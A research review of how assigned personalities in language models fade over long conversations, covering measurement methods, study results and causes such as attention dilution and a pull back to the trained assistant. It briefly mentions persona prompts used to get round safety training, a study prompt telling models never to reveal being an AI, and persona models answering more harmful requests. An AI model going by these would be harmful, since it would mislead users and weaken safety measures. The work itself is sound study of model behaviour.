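Counts of linguistic features are exact and take little computation, so they are easy to repeat for every message. They work best for personality traits that the designer specified as writing rules, such as the use of "let's" and "we" in the trip planner's high-agreeableness keys. They need adjusting for message length, since a 300-word itinerary has more room for friendly words than a ten-word question. A count can also stay high after the behaviour has become mechanical. An assistant that ends every message with "Happy to help!" would keep a high count even if it ignored the traveller's news about her anniversary.

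An agent's choices in the task, such as whether a cautious travel adviser still recommends the longer connection, reveal effects of personality that tone can hide. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which personas explained much of the variation in models' survey answers but had little effect on how the models labelled texts. A personality that is obvious in a questionnaire may therefore have little effect on the agent's decisions.

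The drawback of measuring personality through choices is that a conversation contains few comparable ones. If the adviser recommends only one flight, there is no earlier recommendation to compare it with. A researcher could have the traveller ask about two connections of similar length, one near the start of the conversation and one near the end, and swap their order in half of the conversations. A choice that never differed from the baseline can't be used to detect fading. Some differences from the baseline will also be unwanted.

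### Reserved traits in short replies

Some personalities consist largely of things the agent doesn't do. A reserved assistant doesn't joke, volunteer opinions or use exclamation marks, but neither does an ordinary assistant when it asks, "Which dates suit you?" A rater can't tell them apart from that question alone. Even in the scripted study by Völkel and colleagues, which fully controlled the wording, users didn't see the introverted chatbot as more introverted than the average one.

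The low-symptom personas in *Stable Personas* illustrate the difficulty. At turn 6, they reported 0.76 points on the questionnaire, compared with 14.9 for models with no persona. Observers gave them 0.10 and the no-persona models 1.38. The gap was about 14 points in the self-reports but just over one in the observers' ratings, because the observers saw few symptoms in either group. Their scores were so close to zero that they could hardly fall further.

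An assistant's reserve shows when someone gives it a chance to be sociable. If a traveller mentions that she just got engaged, a talkative assistant will probably ask about it, while a reserved one might congratulate her briefly and return to her travel dates. Raters can also compare two replies to the same message and pick the more reserved one, which is easier than scoring a single short reply from 1 to 5.

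### Checking the judges against people

Most studies use language models as raters because human raters are slow and expensive. Several models may give similar ratings and still share a bias, so researchers also need people to rate some of the same text.

In *Stable Personas*, five psychologists rated 20 accounts of a working day. Their average ratings agreed closely with those of the model judges, at .95 where 1 is perfect agreement, but with so few accounts the plausible range was .57 to .99. The sample mixed high, moderate and low personas, whose average scores differed by up to 20 points, so this agreement doesn't establish that the judges can detect a decline of three or four points. The accounts were also single responses, not late segments of conversations. In the conversations, the judges' agreement with each other fell from .83 at turn 6 to .69 at turn 18, possibly in part because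 the personas had become harder to tell apart.

Luo and Laban's results show that a judge model can be accurate on one kind of text and unreliable on another. They used a model to detect echoing, in which an agent slips into its partner's role, as when a client starts giving advice. With ordinary transcripts, where echoing was common, human annotators confirmed about 97% of the cases that the judge flagged in a sample. With relabelled histories, the judge still flagged 3% to 24% of conversations, depending on the pair of models, but the annotators found no echoing.

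### A good average can hide a decline

Averaging scores across a conversation can hide whether the personality lasted, even when the scores themselves are trustworthy. The table gives invented warmth ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, for two assistants given a warm persona and a no-persona baseline over six rounds.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
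| Assistant B | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Baseline | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Both assistants average 4.1, well above the baseline. But by round 6, Assistant A is barely warmer than a model with no persona, while Assistant B is as distinct from that model as it was at the start.

A simple retention index expresses this as a single number for each round:

$$R_t = \frac{P_t - B_t}{P_1 - B_1}$$

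Here $P_t$ is the average score with the persona at round $t$, and $B_t$ is the average score without it. An index of 1 means the whole initial difference remains, 0 means none of it does, and a value above 1 means the difference has grown. For Assistant A at round 6, the index is (3.2 − 3.0) / (4.8 − 2.8) = 0.10. For Assistant B, it is (4.2 − 3.0) / (4.0 − 2.8) = 1.00. The formula also works for reserved personas, because both differences are then negative.

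The baseline has to come from the same round because the task and the user can change any assistant's tone. With the round 1 baseline of 2.8, Assistant A's index at round 6 would be 0.20, twice the correct value. An old baseline can also make the index too low. If the last message is a dry itinerary, the baseline might fall from 2.8 to 2.0 and a warm assistant's score from 4.8 to 4.0. The gap is still 2.0, so the index is 1. The old baseline would give (4.0 − 2.8) / 2.0 = 0.6 and wrongly suggest that the assistant had lost some of its personality.

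*Stable Personas* reports averages that allow the same calculation with real data, starting from turn 6, the earliest measurement.

| Persona and measure | Gap at turn 6 | Gap at turn 18 | Retention index |
|---|---|---|---|
| High symptoms, self-report | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.98 |
| High symptoms, observers | 16.1 | 12.2 | 0.76 |
| Moderate symptoms, self-report | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.79 |
| Moderate symptoms, observers | 11.8 | 9.0 | 0.76 |
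| Low symptoms, self-report | −14.1 | −14.4 | 1.02 |
| Low symptoms, observers | −1.3 | −1.5 | 1.17 |

The high-symptom personas lost about a quarter of their distinctness in twelve turns according to the observers' ratings, but the questionnaire registered almost none of this loss. Neither figure includes any loss before turn 6.

The index is unreliable when the first gap is small. The moderate personas' self-reports averaged 16.8 at both turns, yet their index fell to 0.79 because the baseline rose by 0.4 points. The index of 1.17 for low symptoms likewise comes from a change of about 0.2 points on a 36-point scale. Researchers should therefore report the gaps, and add the index only when the first gap is clearly larger than the measurement error. A high index also doesn't mean that the persona matched its designer's intent in the first place. An assistant that was slightly warm in round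 1 and stayed that way would score 1, even if its designer wanted it to be enthusiastic.

### A minimum test

A researcher who wants to claim that a personality lasted through a task should do at least the following:

1. Run the whole task many times with the persona and with the no-persona baseline, using the same user script or simulated user for both.
2. Compare early, middle and late segments, with similar occasions to show the trait in each.
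3. Have raters score the segments in shuffled order without seeing the persona, and have people rate a sample that includes late segments from both groups.
4. Calculate the retention index from these ratings, with a margin of error that treats each conversation as one unit, since rounds in the same conversation aren't independent.
5. Set the lowest acceptable index in advance, and make the claim only if the whole margin of error at the final segment lies above it.
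6. Report how many conversations ended early. If the least friendly ones stop at round 4, the average for round 6 will look better than it should.

Questionnaires and probes on side copies of the conversation are also useful. If a late questionnaire still matches the persona but the ratings have fallen, the model can still describe the personality but has stopped showing it or has had fewer occasions to. If the questionnaire match has fallen too, even a direct question no longer brings the personality back.

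## What happens to an assigned personality over a long conversation

The most thorough test of assigned personas in long conversations is *Persistent Personas?*, which Luz de Araujo and colleagues published at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. It tests the same personas in interviews and task conversations, with a no-persona baseline in both. Other studies report larger, smaller or no changes, partly because they used shorter conversations or measured something other than an assigned personality.

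### Eight characters and 102 messages

The researchers assigned seven models eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the hunter Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the office manager Michael Scott and HAL 9000. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron. The system prompt consisted of a paragraph describing the character, plus four instructions, including one to stay in character and never reveal being an AI.

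Each model then had two kinds of conversation. In the interviews, the user asked about the character, with questions such as "Can you describe your ideal day?" In the task conversations, the user sent real messages that people had written to chatbots, such as requests for a shortbread recipe or a four-day trip to Lyon. Each kind used a list of 102 user messages fixed in advance, so a persona could change the history only through the model's own replies. The researchers ran every conversation twice, with the messages in a different order each time, which gave 36 conversations per model.

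A language model rated the replies from 1 to 5 on three aspects of persona fidelity. Knowledge meant agreement with the character's background, style meant matching the character's personality and values, and in-character consistency meant avoiding remarks about being a language model. One of the researchers also rated 50 of the replies, giving the same score as the model for 64% of them and a score within one point for 94%.

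Luz de Araujo and colleagues also measured how well the models did on standard tests late in a conversation. Holding a new 100-round conversation for each of more than a thousand test questions would have cost too much, so they cut each finished conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full 102 rounds, and placed the conversation up to that point before each test question. To test Lestat after 34 rounds, for example, they gave the model the persona prompt, the first 34 rounds of a Lestat conversation and one test question, and did not add its answer to the conversation.

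Ratings of the conversations themselves are hard to compare, because writing a shortbread recipe gives a model fewer chances to show Lestat's personality than answering a question about his childhood does. With this method, the model answers the same test questions after an interview as after a series of tasks, so a difference in the answers has to come from the conversation history.

### How the characters faded

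All three fidelity ratings fell as the conversations went on, and they fell more in the task conversations. Averaged over characters and models, task replies were significantly worse from round 7 onwards than at the start, while interview replies became significantly worse only in the final rounds. From round 14, task replies were also significantly worse than interview replies.

The interviews and tasks used different messages, which probably explains some of the gap between them. The decline within the task conversations is harder to explain by differences in the messages, because the requests were shuffled and the late ones should have suited role-play about as well as the early ones. But there were only two orders, so a few more of the requests that suited role-play poorly could still have fallen near the end by chance.

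The test questions showed a less consistent difference between interviews and tasks. One set asked about the character's own experiences and expertise, and a judge compared each answer with a reference answer. The models' answers won less often with any amount of history than with none, but this decline did not differ significantly between interviews and tasks. The researchers also asked the characters open questions, had a judge score the Big Five traits, and calculated how far the scores were from each character's reference profile. This error grew over both kinds of conversation, with no significant difference between them at most points. However, the characters' profiles came closer to the baseline's after tasks than after interviews.

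The evidence that tasks are worse for a persona therefore comes mainly from how the characters wrote while doing the tasks. The subject of the earlier conversation mattered less when a question was directly about the character. A traveller using a booking assistant would mostly see replies written during tasks.

As the characters faded, the models went back to their ordinary manner instead of becoming erratic. The researchers used a program to find words and word combinations that distinguished persona replies from baseline replies. When Gemini played Gaston, these patterns included "Magnificent" and the combination of "Gaston" and "fights", while "As an AI" was typical of the baseline. Over the conversations, persona patterns became rarer and baseline patterns more common. After a full conversation of 102 rounds, the program found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns than with no history, with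 a margin of error from about 37% to 46%, so the characters had become much less distinct but had not disappeared.

The persona description and the whole conversation always fit in the model's context window, the limit on how many tokens (words and parts of words) it can take in at once. Each model's longest conversation had between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, while the windows held between 131,000 and a million. Gemini's longest conversation filled less than a tenth of its window. Task conversations and interviews also still differed when the researchers compared them at equal token counts.

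Larger models kept their characters better. The researchers sorted the models into three size classes: the smaller version from each family, the larger version, and Gemini. The loss of fidelity on questions about the character shrank by about 18 percentage points with each step up in size. Gemini was the only model in the top class, so its result could reflect something other than size. Even the largest models lost significant fidelity, and all of them did worse in task conversations.

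### Instructions and refusals

Models with a persona started out worse than the baseline at following general instructions, such as converting a decimal number to binary. Over the interviews they improved until they matched the baseline. Over the task conversations they improved at first, but in later rounds both the persona models and the baseline got worse. The evidence for these changes is weak, because the human rater and the judge model agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. In many cases the two answers were equally good or bad, but the judge still had to pick one.

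A program scored the other instruction test, which had requirements such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions. Personas lowered accuracy overall, and for most of the conversation the persona models' scores did not differ significantly from their starting level. In long task conversations the gap to the baseline closed only because the baseline got worse, which left both versions of the agent following instructions poorly. A closed gap therefore doesn't by itself show that the persona has stopped interfering with the task.

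Fading also affected what the models refused to do. The test used 450 prompts, some harmful and others harmless but similarly worded, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python script. Before any conversation, models with a persona answered harmful requests more often than the baseline did, but also refused more harmless ones. Refusals of harmful requests rose over both kinds of conversation, until the persona models were about as cautious as the baseline. Refusals of harmless requests rose after interviews but fell after tasks. The human rater and the judge agreed on 98% of the refusals they both rated, so these results are much more reliable than those for general instructions.

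The larger Gemma model, playing the scheming witch Mary Sibley, was asked how to stage a massacre for a television show. It answered in character when there was no earlier conversation but refused after a 102-round interview. A late refusal can also be in character. After the same number of rounds, Gemini, playing the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff, declined to give Minnie Mouse's home address on the grounds that Juno was not "some Disney character's personal assistant". The baseline explained that Minnie lives in a fictional world. An assigned personality can therefore persist in the wording of a reply and still make the reply less useful.

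### How far the results apply to a task agent

A model's training data includes a great deal about a famous character such as Lestat, whereas a trait setting such as "warm and talkative" isn't based on any particular character. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) compares known and unknown characters over 6 to 24 turns. A measure of how much the model relied on the dialogue fell by half in both groups, from 3.57 to 1.78 for known characters and from 2.87 to 1.43 for unknown ones. The model depended more on its own earlier output with known characters than with unknown ones at every length, and the analysis suggests that what it had learned about known characters in training harmed the role-play. If so, a trait setting might last better than a famous character. Its fading might also be harder to see, because a warm assistant differs much less from a model's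 default manner than a vampire does.

*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment on plain styles in long conversations. A default, a sarcastic and a cold persona each replied to the same 100 scripts, so the user's side was identical for all three. Each script had 100 user turns, and the topics were entertainment, finance, mental health and medicine. The cold persona is much closer to a low-agreeableness setting than Gaston is.

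The task conversations in *Persistent Personas?* also differ from a booking in that their requests share no goal. They jump from sugar cravings in early sobriety to the Haitian dictator Papa Doc. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that such changes of subject may explain why general instruction following deteriorated late in these conversations. A travel assistant stays with one trip, so its earlier replies remain relevant. But some of the tasks were questions such as "Do you like Lana Del Rey?", which invite a character to give an opinion, and a booking made up of dates and prices offers fewer chances to do so.

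Finally, the system prompt contained a persona but no task instructions. The user supplied every task, so the model never had to follow a persona alongside an order of steps, a rule for stopping or a limit on question marks. The experiment shows that doing tasks can weaken a persona, but it can't show whether putting personality and task instructions in separate parts of the prompt would help.

### Model size and invented life stories

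The older study *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the finding that larger models hold a persona better, but the models in its main experiment had no assigned persona. Pairs of agents discussed 36 personal themes, such as friendship, regrets and childhood, and completed 14 questionnaires after the 12th, 24th and 36th themes. The researchers counted a scale as stable if its score did not change significantly between these points.

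| Model | Stable personality scales (of 12) | All stable scales (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | 7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7 | 27 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7 | 19 |
| Qwen2 7B | 11 | 20 |
| Qwen2 72B | 11 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 5 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models drift more, but size made almost no difference on the personality scales. Across all 40 scales, the smallest model in each open family was the most stable. Most of that difference comes from scales about relationships, including how the agents felt about each other. On the personality scales, the two Mixtral models tied on the number of stable scales, as did the two Qwen models, and only the largest Llama did worse than the smaller Llama models.

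The researchers think the larger models' scores changed more because those models made up life stories. When asked about a regret, a large model would invent one, which then became part of the conversation history and shaped later answers. Small models more often responded that they were an AI and explained the concept of regret. Their scores changed less, but largely because they had not taken on a personality that could change.

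The researchers then gave GPT-4o and the largest Llama personas that were either outgoing and goal-oriented or sensitive and empathetic. GPT-4o had 5 stable scales without a persona, 2 with the outgoing personas and 6 with the sensitive ones. Llama had 7 without a persona, 16 with the outgoing personas and 10 with the sensitive ones. Part of Llama's improvement may be an artefact, because the researchers ran 20 conversations without personas but only 10 with each type. Real changes are harder to detect in a smaller sample, and scales with no detected change counted as stable. GPT-4o's result is stronger evidence, because most of its scales were unstable even though the smaller sample made them more likely to count as stable.

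These results are compatible with those of *Persistent Personas?*, since a large model may be quick to invent a persona when it has none and better at keeping to a detailed one when it is given one. The two studies also define success differently. A questionnaire score can stay the same without matching the persona, whereas fidelity ratings compare each reply with the character. Because models were talking to models, the partner's replies may also have contributed to the changes. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes 20-turn debates in which copies of the same model started from similar text and ended in a style typical of that model, even when neither copy had a side to defend.

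### Whether drift levels off

A designer might be able to accept a personality that fades at first and then settles. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift does settle. They compared three open models with GPT-4.1, a stronger model given the same goal and history. At each turn, they measured how much each model's next-word probabilities differed from GPT-4.1's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

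In one experiment, the models played customers who wanted to exchange a product or book a flight. In the other, they rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, including an academic tone, while the user pressed for something more conversational. The divergence went up and down but did not keep rising. Dongre and colleagues explain this with a force that pulls the model back towards an equilibrium, and they estimate it with the equation

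$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \eta_t$$

Here $D_t$ is the divergence at turn $t$, $a$ and $b$ are estimated constants, and $\eta_t$ is random noise. If $b$ is negative, a high divergence tends to be followed by a fall. The equilibrium is $D_t = -a/b$, where the expected change is zero. For Llama 3.1 70B, $a$ was 15.507 and $b$ was −1.049, so the equilibrium was about 14.8.

A negative $b$ is weaker evidence than it looks. Adding $D_t$ to both sides gives

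$$D_{t+1} = a + (1 + b)D_t + \eta_t$$

If $b$ is −1, the term with $D_t$ disappears, and the next divergence doesn't depend on the current one. Random values scattered around a fixed average would produce the same result, with nothing pulling them back. The estimate for Llama 70B is very close to −1. For the 8B model with reminders, $b$ was −2.444, so every deviation would change sign and grow by 44% at the next turn, and the divergence would never settle. Estimates from such short conversations are probably too noisy to show how divergence changes from turn to turn.

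Over eight to ten turns, these models did not move steadily further from GPT-4.1, but they were not close to it to begin with. A judge gave the simulated customers average scores of 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5 for matching their profile, goal and context. Repeating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised the scores to between 3.3 and 3.4. However, Llama 70B's estimated equilibrium divergence from GPT-4.1 rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7.

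The experiment was about goals much more than personality, and it ended at about the point where the characters in *Persistent Personas?* had only begun to fade. A flat line also doesn't show how much of a personality is left, because the line would be flat even if the assistant had already returned to its default tone.

### Models released in 2026

All the models in *Persistent Personas?* date from 2025. Newer models have been tested, but on somewhat different questions. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the longest conversations, 57 real work sessions with coding agents, ranging from 28 to 2,484 user turns. Most of the sessions were single long projects, so they come closer to one continuous task than a list of unrelated requests does. The persona was the model's default, the reserved assistant that its provider trained, not an assigned one.

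The researchers copied each session at different points and asked the model questions such as what its favourite programming language was. A model might say it has no preferences in a fresh chat, but name Python after a long session and praise how quickly it gives feedback. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the assistant's usual manner. The drift score was the difference between the scores after meaningless filler text of the same length and the scores after the real session, so zero means the session made no difference.

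Of 23 models tested on one session, 17 had a drift score of at least 0.30. In a later test, from September 2026, three newer models differed greatly:

| Model | Drift score (0–3 scale) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.20 | 1.07 to 1.32 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.16 | 0.10 to 0.21 |
| GPT-6 | 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.06 |

GPT-6 most clearly kept its persona, with a score above zero in only four of ten sessions. Opus 5 changed more than any model in the original group, so newer models are not necessarily more stable. The size of the effect also depends on which model judges it. Over the full set of sessions, where Claude Sonnet 5 answered the questions, the average score ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judge models. The judges agreed more closely on which models drifted more than others.

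The change was already present at the first check, about a tenth of the way through each session, and then declined very slightly. In the longest session, that check came after roughly 250 user turns, which can be a long time for a user. In a finer-grained test of four Anthropic models, some changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Text from an unrelated work session had about the same effect as the real history, but filler did not. Ding and colleagues therefore attribute the change to the kind of text in the history rather than its length.

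Changes in the default persona may not predict changes in an assigned one. The models in this study became more personal, with stronger opinions and fewer disclaimers. The same change could look like better fidelity in an assistant assigned an opinionated personality, but it would be a failure in one assigned a reserved personality. The subject of the conversation also matters, since *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models stayed close to their default persona in coding and writing conversations but drifted from it in therapy and philosophy ones.

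*AgentPersonaBench* (2026) does use assigned traits, though the models play users instead of assistants. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.6% of tasks that tested one trait and 80.6% of those that tested three at once. Smaller models dropped much further, GPT-6 Luna from 74.4% to 45.7% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 64.8% to 36.4%. A personality layer that sets all of the Big Five traits, as in the trip planner, might therefore work well on a leading model and poorly on a cheaper one from the same company.

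Models in that benchmark followed their traits much less reliably in chats of several turns than in single-turn surveys. The chats included another speaker who nudged them towards choices that didn't fit the persona, so the drop may come from this pressure, the longer conversation or both. A cautious travel assistant can face similar pressure if it recommends a long connection three times and the traveller says each time that they'd prefer the short one.

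### Ten rounds and a hundred

The studies cover such different lengths and situations that their results can't be placed on a single curve.

| Study | Length | Conversation | Persona | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dongre and colleagues | 8 to 10 turns | Simulated customers; rewriting under rules | A customer's goal and profile, or writing rules | No steady rise in divergence |
| Rahman and Desai | About 12 rounds | Planning one trip | Five traits at one level | Not measured |
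| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | 18 turns | A working day | Levels of ADHD symptoms | Observers' ratings fell, self-reports did not |
| Choi and colleagues | 36 themes | Personal talk between agents | None, or a short description | Most scales changed in larger models |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | 102 rounds | Interviews; unrelated tasks | Fictional characters | Task replies worse from round 7 |
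| Ding and colleagues | 28 to 2,484 user turns | Real work sessions | The default assistant | Present at the first check, then slightly lower |

A ten-round booking ends before most of the decline in *Persistent Personas?* could happen, but it includes round 7, when task replies first became significantly worse. That result is an average over 112 task conversations with personas, enough that even a small drop can be statistically significant. A traveller might not mind a few rounds of slightly weaker style. Li and colleagues also found significant drift within eight rounds, using older models, so a personality may not last even through a short conversation.

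The test questions provide little information about what happens within those ten rounds, because the cut points were about 11 rounds apart. The first test with any history came when a typical booking would be over. By then the characters were already significantly further from their Big Five profiles and worse at answering questions about themselves. This comparison can't separate the effect of 11 rounds from the effect of having any history at all. If most of the change happens in the first exchange or two, as it did for some of the coding models, a shorter booking would not avoid it.

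A 100-round session supports stronger conclusions about personality loss, but few conversations are that long. Luz de Araujo and colleagues note that their dialogues were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The 41% reduction in distinguishing patterns is therefore relevant to long coding sessions and to a tutor or companion that keeps one conversation going for weeks, but it would greatly overstate the loss in an ordinary hotel booking.

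Studies of short booking conversations tend to score each conversation as a whole. In the hotel and restaurant dialogues by Shoaeinaeini and colleagues, judges named each simulated customer's three most evident traits and rated how visible each trait was. The assigned trait scored zero if it wasn't among the three. Extraverted and neurotic customers both averaged 4.9 out of 5, so a strong personality can be visible in a short task. Introverted customers averaged 1.0 and those low in openness only 0.1, although both groups' trait descriptions had scored above 4.6 on a questionnaire. The judges mostly mistook customers in these two groups for ordinary users. These customers wrote about seven words per turn, while the others averaged between 12 and 37.

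Traits like these may never be visible, so fading is hardly the main problem for them. A single score for the whole booking could also hide any fading in the traits that are visible.

### Divided and mixed prompts over time

No published study appears to compare divided and mixed prompts at several points in a conversation. Rahman and Desai varied the level of the traits but used the same prompt layout for all three agents. The prompts for the characters in *Persistent Personas?* and the personas in Choi and colleagues' study contained no procedure to separate from the personality.

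The comparison would not be difficult to set up. A researcher could take the trip planner's instructions and write two versions of the prompt with the same sentences. One version would keep personality and procedure under separate headings, and the other would mix the sentences together. Both would run with the same model and the same simulated travellers, and raters who had not seen the prompts would score early and late replies. The effect of the layout on persistence would be

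$$(D_{\text{late}} - D_{\text{early}}) - (M_{\text{late}} - M_{\text{early}})$$

where $D$ is how closely the agent matches its assigned personality with the divided prompt and $M$ is the same score with the mixed one. If both agents lost half a point, the result would be zero, and the headings would have made the prompt easier to edit without making the personality last any longer. A positive result would mean that the divided prompt had slowed the fading.

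Both versions would need to keep the trip planner's eight opinion lines, because these recurring cues could make a personality last longer even if the headings had no effect.

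## Why an assigned personality fades

Separate headings could slow the fading only if they affected its cause, which researchers have not settled. The persona text may have less effect on each reply as the conversation grows. The model may also return to the style its provider trained into it, copy the neutral replies it has already written, or drop the persona when a request is demanding. Several of these could happen at once, and each could produce the convergence on the no-persona baseline that *Persistent Personas?* found. Under each explanation, different kinds of conversation should weaken a personality most.

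### A smaller share of attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compute each new token. A transformer has many attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight. The weights in a head add up to 1, and tokens with larger weights generally have more effect on what the model writes next.

If every token received equal attention, the persona's share would depend only on its length relative to the whole context. A 600-token persona would get 60% of the attention in a 1,000-token context and 1% in a 60,000-token one. Each new message would reduce that share, whatever the message was about.

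Li and colleagues found early evidence that something like this happens. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. They repeated this with 200 random pairs of prompts. One prompt was "Always reply in French", and another told the model to be very happy. To test whether a model still followed its prompt at a given round, they replaced the user's message with a set question, and a short program scored the answer, for example by how much of it was in French. Scores fell significantly within the eight rounds. GPT-3.5 did better but still lost 10%.

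The researchers then measured attention in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. In one attention head, the share of attention on the system prompt dropped sharply from each round to the next but stayed roughly level while the model was writing a reply. If a longer context simply diluted the prompt, the share would also fall during replies, because the model's own words lengthen the context too. Li and colleagues attribute the drops to the user's messages, which introduce text unlike the prompt, and they support this with an idealised mathematical model. They acknowledge that the measurement shows only that attention loss and drift occur together. It also covers only one head, in a different model from the one whose drift they measured.

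Their remedy, split-softmax, tests the idea more directly. Softmax is the function that turns a head's raw scores into weights. If $\pi$ is the system prompt's total weight, split-softmax raises it to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights to compensate:

$$\alpha'_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,\alpha_i & \text{if token } i \text{ is in the system prompt} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

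Here $\alpha_i$ is the original weight of token $i$ and $\alpha'_i$ is the new one. With $k = 0.5$, a prompt that had 4% of the attention gets 20%. With $k = 1$, the weights stay the same.

Split-softmax made the prompted behaviour more stable, but stronger settings lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For the same loss on MMLU, it worked at least as well as repeating the system prompt, doing better in early rounds and worse in later ones. It also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which customers of a commercial model don't have.

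The improvement shows that attention to the prompt matters, but it doesn't establish that losing attention caused the drift, because extra weight on an instruction would probably strengthen it whatever had weakened it. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) compared two ways of boosting attention to an instruction. One boost grew with the context to offset dilution, and the other was constant, with the same average size. In conversations of several turns, the growing boost tended to improve compliance, but no more than the constant one did. If dilution were the main problem, the growing boost should have done better. However, the differences were only trends, and the growing boost also made the models echo the instruction in their replies.

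Xiang also measured how quickly a prompt's effect fades inside a model. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, and compared the model's internal states along that text. The difference shrank roughly in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt and $\alpha$ is now the rate of decay. Equal weights would give $\alpha = 1$, so a tenth of the effect would remain at ten times the distance. Trained models had values of about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers, so between a fifth and just over a quarter would remain at ten times the distance.

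Attention in real models is very uneven. In three early layers of one trained model, the token with the most weight typically had more than ten million times as much as the token with the least. Much of the weight often goes to the first token, whatever it is, so a prompt can receive a large share of attention without having much effect. Xiang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models may retain a prompt better.

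Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, removed the effect of length by computing attention in two separate pathways, one for the instruction and one for the rest of the conversation:

$$a = 0.6\,a_{\text{instruction}} + 0.4\,a_{\text{conversation}}$$

The instruction's pathway contributes 60% of the output $a$, however long the conversation is. In 50-round conversations where one earlier reply had broken the instruction, the method raised Gemma2 27B's compliance from 31.8% to 81.2%. It lowered the smaller Gemma 7B's compliance from 57.5% to 38.9%, mainly because the model often avoided answering. At weights of 0.8 and above, Gemma 7B's replies turned into repeated nonsense words.

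Judging by these interventions, weak attention to the prompt probably contributes to fading. But conversation length alone can't explain why personas were weaker in task conversations than in interviews with the same number of tokens, or why models still describe their personas accurately in questionnaires after their ordinary replies have changed.

### A return to the trained assistant

Companies train a language model to answer as a helpful assistant before releasing it. A persona prompt moves the model away from that default, and the personality could fade because the model moves back toward it.

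*The Assistant Axis* located the default assistant personality inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, using five prompts per role. For each role, they averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing. They then averaged the activations for ordinary answers and subtracted the average across roles. A reply's position along the resulting direction indicates how close the model is to its usual assistant personality.

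Moving the activations along this direction changed how the models behaved. When Qwen was prompted to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. After the researchers moved its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

The researchers used the axis to follow simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, in which the models stayed near their default during coding and writing but not during therapy-like or philosophical talk. These models had no system prompt, so they drifted away from the default assistant, whereas an assigned persona may fade towards it. If a sarcastic travel assistant became polite and methodical, its new manner would count as stable on the axis. Still, the kinds of requests that keep an ordinary model near its default might also bring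 a model with a persona back to it. This could explain why characters faded faster during tasks, but it is an inference from models that had no assigned persona.

The model's position on the axis also depended more on the user's latest message than it would have in a gradual slide. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Replies tended to be assistant-like after practical questions and less so after emotional disclosures.

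To keep models near their default, the researchers limited the activations with this rule:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the assistant direction (with length 1), $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the activation's position along that direction, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 5 and the position is 3, the rule adds 2 to reach 5. If the position is 6, nothing changes. Applying the limit to several layers at once cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get around a model's safety training, without hurting scores on four tests of ability.

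This limit could harm an assigned personality because it works against personas that a designer wants as well as those an attacker wants, at least if they are far from the default. Reversing the rule, so that it sets a highest position instead of a lowest one, would test the explanation. If a sarcastic assistant then stayed sarcastic through a booking, that would suggest that the return to the default is a cause of fading. The researchers describe the reversed rule as a simple change to the formula, but their experiment was about protecting the default.

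A pull towards the default should also affect some personalities more than others. Llama's ordinary activations were most similar to those for traits such as "patient" and "supportive", and least similar to those for "petty" and "sarcastic". A sarcastic travel assistant therefore has further to drift back than a patient one. If dilution is the cause, both should lose the same proportion of their initial difference from the baseline, because in Xiang's measurements the effect of choosing between two completely unrelated prompts faded at about the same rate as the effect of changing a single word. If the sarcastic assistant lost a larger proportion, the pull towards the default would be the better explanation.

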